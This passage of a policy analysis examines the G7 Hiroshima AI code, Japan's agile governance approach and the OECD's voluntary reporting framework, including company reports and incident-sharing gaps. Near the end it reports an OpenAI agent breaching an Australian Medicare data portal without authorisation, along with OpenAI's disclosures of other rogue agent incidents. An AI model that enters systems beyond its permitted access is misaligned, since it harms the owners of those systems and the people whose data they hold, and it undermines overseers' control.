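One sentence in the code's preamble probably does come from METI's project. The G7 asks developers to respect the rule of law, human rights, due process and democracy, among other values, while "harnessing the opportunities of innovation". The Takasaki paragraph on agile governance contains the same phrase and the same four values. Software developers are not usually asked to respect due process, but METI's taskforce had built its principles around due process. In Takasaki, however, the ministers were describing the agile legal frameworks that governments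 needed, whereas in the code the G7 only tells developers to respect the values.

In the AI section of the Takasaki declaration, the G7 ministers stressed interoperability between AI governance frameworks, while recognising that policy instruments might vary across the G7. The leaders reused much of that sentence in May, and the ministers repeated it almost word for word in December.

Several features of the code match agile governance, whatever their source. The G7 calls the code a "living document", to be updated as necessary with the help of multistakeholder consultations. Each jurisdiction can implement the actions in its own way. The code also encourages developers to assess themselves and calls for them to update their risk policies regularly, which resembles the inner loop of METI's cycle.

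The promise to update the code is weaker than METI's outer loop because the G7 set no date for a review and gave no test of whether an action was working. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group, keeps a timeline and document list, *Hiroshima AI Process*, that runs to May 2026 and includes no revised code. By contrast, Japan's ministries updated their AI Guidelines for Business twice in the first year, according to Yoshinaga.

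The consultation was real but hurried. The Commission sought comments on a draft that the governments had already agreed to release for that purpose, and the leaders approved the final text within weeks. In METI's model, by contrast, the people affected help set the goals as well as comment on the result.

Governments' freedom to choose how to apply the principles is the closest match to what Habuka had argued for. In September the ministers said that governments could use laws, voluntary commitments or a combination of the two. But the EU needed that freedom as much as Japan did, because it was about to pass a binding law and could not accept a G7 text that ruled one out.

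The code differs from METI's position on the future role of law. METI's expert group had given guidelines the main role, whereas the G7 asks developers to follow the code "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". The White House had likewise called its commitments a first step towards binding obligations. The code leaves both options open, but its wording suits a stopgap better than the arrangement METI preferred.

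### What another host might have obtained

A G7 agreement is not legally binding whichever country presides, so the code's voluntary form is poor evidence of Japanese influence. The EU, the member furthest along with a binding AI law, was proposing a voluntary code before the working group had published anything. The United States soon had voluntary commitments and wanted an international code to follow. If Italy or France had chaired the G7, it would probably have reached a similar text, though perhaps later or with less attention to countries outside the group.

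It is also possible that Brussels and Washington would have produced the code alone. Vestager said in June that moving faster than the G7's timetable would be even better. Under Japan's presidency, the work instead went through a group in which Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom also had a say. An experienced MIC official chaired the group, and its members met their deadline.

In December, under Japan's presidency, the ministers agreed to seek support from other governments, encourage developers to commit to the code, and work with the OECD on ways to monitor its use. Italy took over the presidency in 2024, but Japan kept promoting the code and launched the Friends Group of supporting countries that May.

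## Whether a voluntary code with public reporting is enough

Outsiders can judge whether companies follow a voluntary code only if the companies reveal what they do. In March 2024, under Italy's presidency, G7 ministers called for ways to monitor how developers apply the code. The OECD drafted a questionnaire with G7 governments and outside experts, and 20 organisations from 10 countries tested it between July and September, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD launched the final version, called the reporting framework, in February 2025.

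### How the reporting framework works

The 2025 questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections, on topics including risk evaluation, security, incidents and the labelling of AI-generated content. It was open to organisations that developed or deployed advanced AI and were based in a country that belonged to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adhered to the OECD's Recommendation on AI. These details come from *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the fullest outside review so far. ("HAIP" stands for Hiroshima AI Process.) The Center for Democracy and Technology and the Brookings Institution produced the review, and Brookings receives donations from Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

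The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires an organisation to answer every question, attest that the answers are true to the best of its knowledge, and report again at least every 12 months. The OECD publishes the answers in full. Its staff check that the organisation is eligible, has answered all the questions and has provided working links, but they do not check the substance of the answers.

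Organisations that commit to the code and file a report appear on a public list called the HAIP Brand, which the OECD says is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance. The OECD may remove an organisation that reports late, ignores a request for more information, gives inaccurate answers or acts contrary to its report. Removal is the only penalty in these rules. OECD staff do not check the answers, so someone else would usually have to notice a problem.

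### From action 4 to two companies' answers

Under action 4 of the code, the G7 asks developers to "work towards" sharing information responsibly and reporting incidents to one another, governments, civil society and academics. The information includes safety and security risks and dangerous capabilities, and developers should also share it with public authorities "as appropriate". The G7 did not define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one.

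In the first section of its 2025 questionnaire, the OECD asked whether organisations use incident reports, including those from other organisations, to help identify risks. OpenAI and Anthropic each answered with the single word "yes" in their reports, both titled *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025).

The next question covered how organisations measure risk, whether a wide range of people can report incidents and flaws to them, and whether they reward people for doing so. OpenAI listed a policy for researchers who find security flaws, a form for users to report unexpected model behaviour, and a programme that pays for bug reports. Anthropic began its answer by referring readers to material it had published elsewhere.

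OpenAI's answer is useful to someone who has found a flaw, but it describes how the company receives information, and action 4 is mainly about sharing information with others. Elsewhere in its report, OpenAI wrote that it shares insights about threats such as targeted phishing with other AI labs. A company could answer both of these early questions truthfully without describing any incidents, though the OECD returned to incidents in a later section on governance.

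Companies also share some information outside the OECD's reporting system. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and new capabilities relevant to national security and public safety. Meta signed the agreement but has never filed an OECD report, so a company missing from the OECD's list may still be sharing information privately.

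### What the first reports revealed

The OECD had published 25 reports by the end of 2025. *How are AI developers managing risks?* (OECD, 2025) reviewed the first 20. It found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to test their systems, and that large technology firms tended to be ahead, particularly in assessing risks to society as a whole. These findings may well be accurate, but they are based on self-reports from organisations that volunteered.

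Bogen and colleagues read 24 of the reports, surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of those involved. They found that the exercise had helped companies clarify who was responsible for what and find gaps in their policies. They criticised most answers as too general to compare or verify. Companies described testing programmes but rarely gave error rates or other results, and most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned.

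The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Bogen and colleagues' appendix lists Microsoft's at 60, OpenAI's at 30 and Anthropic's at 10. A third of the organisations relied heavily on links, which makes changes hard to track because a company can rewrite the linked page at any time. The reviewers also noticed that, paradoxically, companies under intense public scrutiny and with plenty of staff to write a detailed answer may give less detail and refer readers to documents they already control.

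Supporters expect companies to report well because doing so gives them a commercial advantage. Salesforce argues this in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*. This works only if customers can tell a careful company from a careless one, which Bogen and colleagues found difficult. Researchers at the University of Tokyo, who interviewed 11 of the first reporting organisations, met objections when they proposed ranking or scoring the reports. Companies have an obvious reason to dislike being ranked, but without some comparison, customers have little basis for favouring the careful ones.

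### Version 2.0 and the missing developers

The OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026, during France's presidency. According to the OECD (2026), the new version is simpler for small companies, has separate questions for model developers, application developers and deployers, and covers AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). Several questions now combine tick-boxes with written answers. Bogen and colleagues had recommended the separate questions and the mixed format in January.

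The OECD used the questionnaire, collected complaints and redesigned it within 16 months, while the G7 left the code unchanged. This is close to the inner loop of METI's cycle. But the new version did not fix the problem of verification, as the OECD still warns readers that it does not review or verify reports before publishing them.

More than 50 organisations pledged to use the new version. The OECD encouraged them to file by 1 September to be included in its next review. It received 31 reports between June and September, according to its 23 November post *Inside AI risk management*, and published four more in November. Only about 20 of the organisations that pledged had filed by the end of November. The OECD has not yet published the second review and will now include reports that arrive by 15 January 2027, so the others still have time to be included.

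The OECD's public list at the end of November gives this picture of some leading developers:

| Developer | Report in 2025 | Report in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Apparently (the entry has no name) |
| Cohere | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No, despite a pledge |
| Mistral AI | No | No, despite a pledge |
| Meta, xAI | No | No |

No Chinese developer is on the list either. Nine of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 had not filed again, though reports are due every 12 months. The nine include SoftBank and Preferred Networks, two of the Japanese companies that joined in the first round.

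French organisations also raised the 2026 total, submitting ten of the 35 reports. None of the ten had reported the year before, so the host government's recruiting probably mattered. None of the 60 reports from the two years came from Britain or Italy, although Italy held the presidency when the OECD designed the framework.

Governments have been easier to recruit. Habuka and Socol de la Osa note that the Friends Group had 49 members at its launch in May 2024. It had 66 by March 2026, when it met in Tokyo and announced an action plan for the year. CAIDP also counts 38 organisations in the Partners' Community, a companion group of companies, charities and international bodies. Yet the 60 reports come from only 11 countries. In January 2026, Bogen and colleagues found that the OECD's eligibility rules excluded organisations from 13 Friends Group countries, including Indonesia, Nigeria and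 the United Arab Emirates. A government can join the group without any company in its country filing a report, so membership is a poor measure of whether developers follow the code.

### Habuka's case for interoperability

Habuka measures success differently. In *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action* (CSIS, October 2025), he argues that the Hiroshima process works because it lets countries with different values connect their rules without agreeing on everything. He contrasts this with the United States, which he thinks is trying to export the current administration's values along with its AI. American policy, for instance, called for removing references to diversity and climate change from a national framework on AI risk.

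The EU treats software that evaluates workers as high-risk and requires human oversight, risk management and technical documents. A company that skips a required step can face enforcement even if nobody was harmed. Japan applies its ordinary labour law and generally acts only when harm results. Habuka attributes part of this difference to culture, because he thinks Japanese people are more comfortable with AI judging humans. He does not consider either approach superior. The risk management that the EU requires is much like what Japan recommends, so a company should be able to do the work once and use it in both places.

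In the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie and Jonathan Salter report on a comparison by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, of version 2.0 with the EU's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose AI. They found that 80% of the questions cover matters that the EU's rules also cover, and that 58% of those, or a little under half of all the questions, align strongly or partially with the rules. A company that has prepared evidence for EU regulators can therefore reuse much of it in a public report.

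It cannot, however, use the report to satisfy the regulators. The OECD's disclaimer says that taking part "does not constitute compliance with, or equivalence to, other frameworks". In 2023 Habuka hoped that an assessment made in one country would eventually count in another. The framework makes the paperwork easier to reuse but does not make one country's assessment count in another.

A shared questionnaire also cannot settle conflicts of values between governments. A company could use the same form to tell the EU how it reduces bias and the US government how it avoids "woke" answers. If the two governments want different things from the same model, the company still has to choose between them or build two versions.

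### How Japan's AI law could use the reports

Japan came close to regulating the most powerful models. Its ruling party recommended new rules for them in February 2024, as did a Cabinet Office white paper that May, but a government study group dropped the idea in February 2025. In CSIS's *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*, Habuka attributes the change to the difficulty of assessing advanced models, the move away from regulation under President Trump, and an election in which the ruling party lost its majority. The last two reasons are political and provide little evidence about how well voluntary measures work.

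The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025 instead, and it came fully into effect on 1 September. Habuka describes it as a plan-do-check-act cycle for the whole country. A headquarters led by the prime minister draws up a plan. Companies have a duty to try to use AI well and to cooperate with the government, but face no penalty if they do not. The government studies cases where AI has infringed people's rights, and can then advise companies or change its policies. Companies that break other laws, such as privacy or copyright law, still face those laws' penalties.

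Habuka suggests that the Japanese government could use the Hiroshima reporting framework when it investigates advanced models. This is probably the best proposed use of the reports. Officials could compare a company's answers with what they know of an incident, ask about the differences and issue advice, none of which the OECD does routinely. But they would have no reports to compare for Meta or xAI, and a company could refuse to answer their questions without breaking the act.

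Habuka had already warned of a related problem in his February 2025 paper, in which companies that cooperate are criticised for what they disclose while those that refuse face no scrutiny. He therefore argued that the government should collect information mainly to find good practice, and limit who sees the sensitive parts. I think he is right about the danger, but his remedy is hard to reconcile with public reporting, which depends on outsiders being free to criticise weak answers. Requiring every large developer to report would address the unfairness more directly.

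Hiroki Habuka speaks partly for companies on this question. According to CSIS's *Unpacking Japan's AI Policy with Hiroki Habuka* (2025), the transcript of a March 2025 event, he had just become representative director of the AI Governance Association of Japan, which has nearly 100 corporate members. He called the connection between soft law and law with sanctions "a big question". He said that following official guidance can sometimes reduce a company's risk of a civil suit in Japan, but that most guidance there is only reference material.

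In a 2024 article, he and Socol de la Osa acknowledge more frankly that soft law comes with no guarantee that companies will follow it and no means of enforcement. They propose improving the code with a common vocabulary, stronger risk management frameworks, consistent standards throughout a system's life, better ways to involve the people affected, redress for those harmed by AI, and guidelines for governments' own use of AI. Redress would change the most, because a questionnaire that companies answer about themselves provides no remedy to people injured by an AI system.

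### The case for binding rules

In a June 2025 statement to G7 leaders, the advocacy group CAIDP welcomed the first reports as a meaningful step but argued that voluntary commitments "will not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights". It called on governments to ban AI that violates human rights, require human oversight and a way to contest decisions, and oblige companies to shut down systems that escape human control. It also urged governments to ratify the Council of Europe's treaty on AI. CAIDP belongs to the Partners' Community, so its criticism comes from a supporter of the process.

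The main advantage of a law is that it applies to companies that would rather not take part. METI usually replies that detailed rules go out of date before legislators can revise them. That objection is serious for a law that specifies how to test a model, but much weaker for a duty to report serious accidents to the authorities, because that duty stays the same whatever technique the model uses.

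METI's theory supports a duty to report accidents. In 2022, METI proposed heavy fines for companies that refused to cooperate after an accident and leniency for those that cooperated. Someone who accepts METI's version of agile governance could therefore agree with CAIDP about reporting accidents but disagree about detailed requirements for AI systems.

Ségerie and Salter see the voluntary framework as a complement to EU law, with the advantage of public reports. Bogen and colleagues would keep it voluntary but strengthen the incentives. They suggest that governments and large customers take good reports into account when they buy or fund AI, much as METI suggested for its own guidelines in 2021. They also want companies to disclose which parts of a report an outsider has audited. They warn that more demanding questions might drive away small companies, which is a good reason to ask less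 of a ten-person start-up, but not of a company as large as OpenAI.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not find out until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The comparison with the G7 code that follows is this report's own, not a finding by the OECD or a regulator.

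A company that follows the spirit of action 4 would tell a government promptly that its agent had entered a government health system. Whether OpenAI broke the code is much harder to say, because the G7 asks companies only to share information "as appropriate". *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) identifies seven choices in designing such a system, including who receives reports, which incidents count, how to enforce reporting and what happens afterwards. The G7 named some possible recipients and left most of the other choices to developers.

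The OECD's framework would not have informed Australia of the breach in June. Companies report once a year and mostly describe their general practices. The OECD published OpenAI's new report on 2 October, after the Australian government had learned of the breach, and did not check its substance. The OECD could ask OpenAI for more information or remove it from the HAIP Brand, but neither step would have informed Australia any earlier.

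The new questions about agents are more relevant. Of the 31 organisations that reported by September, 26 build or deploy agents, according to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*. Twenty of these describe specific ways to identify the risks, but only eight describe assessing the whole system, including the tools an agent can use and the other systems it can reach. A test of the model alone could miss the risk of an agent entering someone else's portal.

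Two points favour the voluntary approach. First, OpenAI did go public about its agents' misbehaviour and had published 19 cases by 16 October, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, October 2026). Second, a legal duty to report would have helped only if OpenAI knew about the breach well before September. In that case, a legal deadline with a fine would have given it a much stronger reason to call Canberra than anything in the code. Otherwise, the failure was mainly in monitoring, which action 2 covers.

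### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026).

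Both promises have close counterparts in the Hiroshima code, which the G7 published three years earlier. It is too early to judge whether the promise to share alerts will lead to a working system for sending them. But if the code's action 4 had already produced such a system, the signatories would have had less reason to make that promise.

The second voluntary text added commitments for companies that were already reporting to the OECD. Its signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, whose new reports the OECD had published the month before. Meta stayed out of both arrangements. Google, which has reported to the OECD, did not sign, and neither did the United States, which had endorsed the Hiroshima code in 2023.
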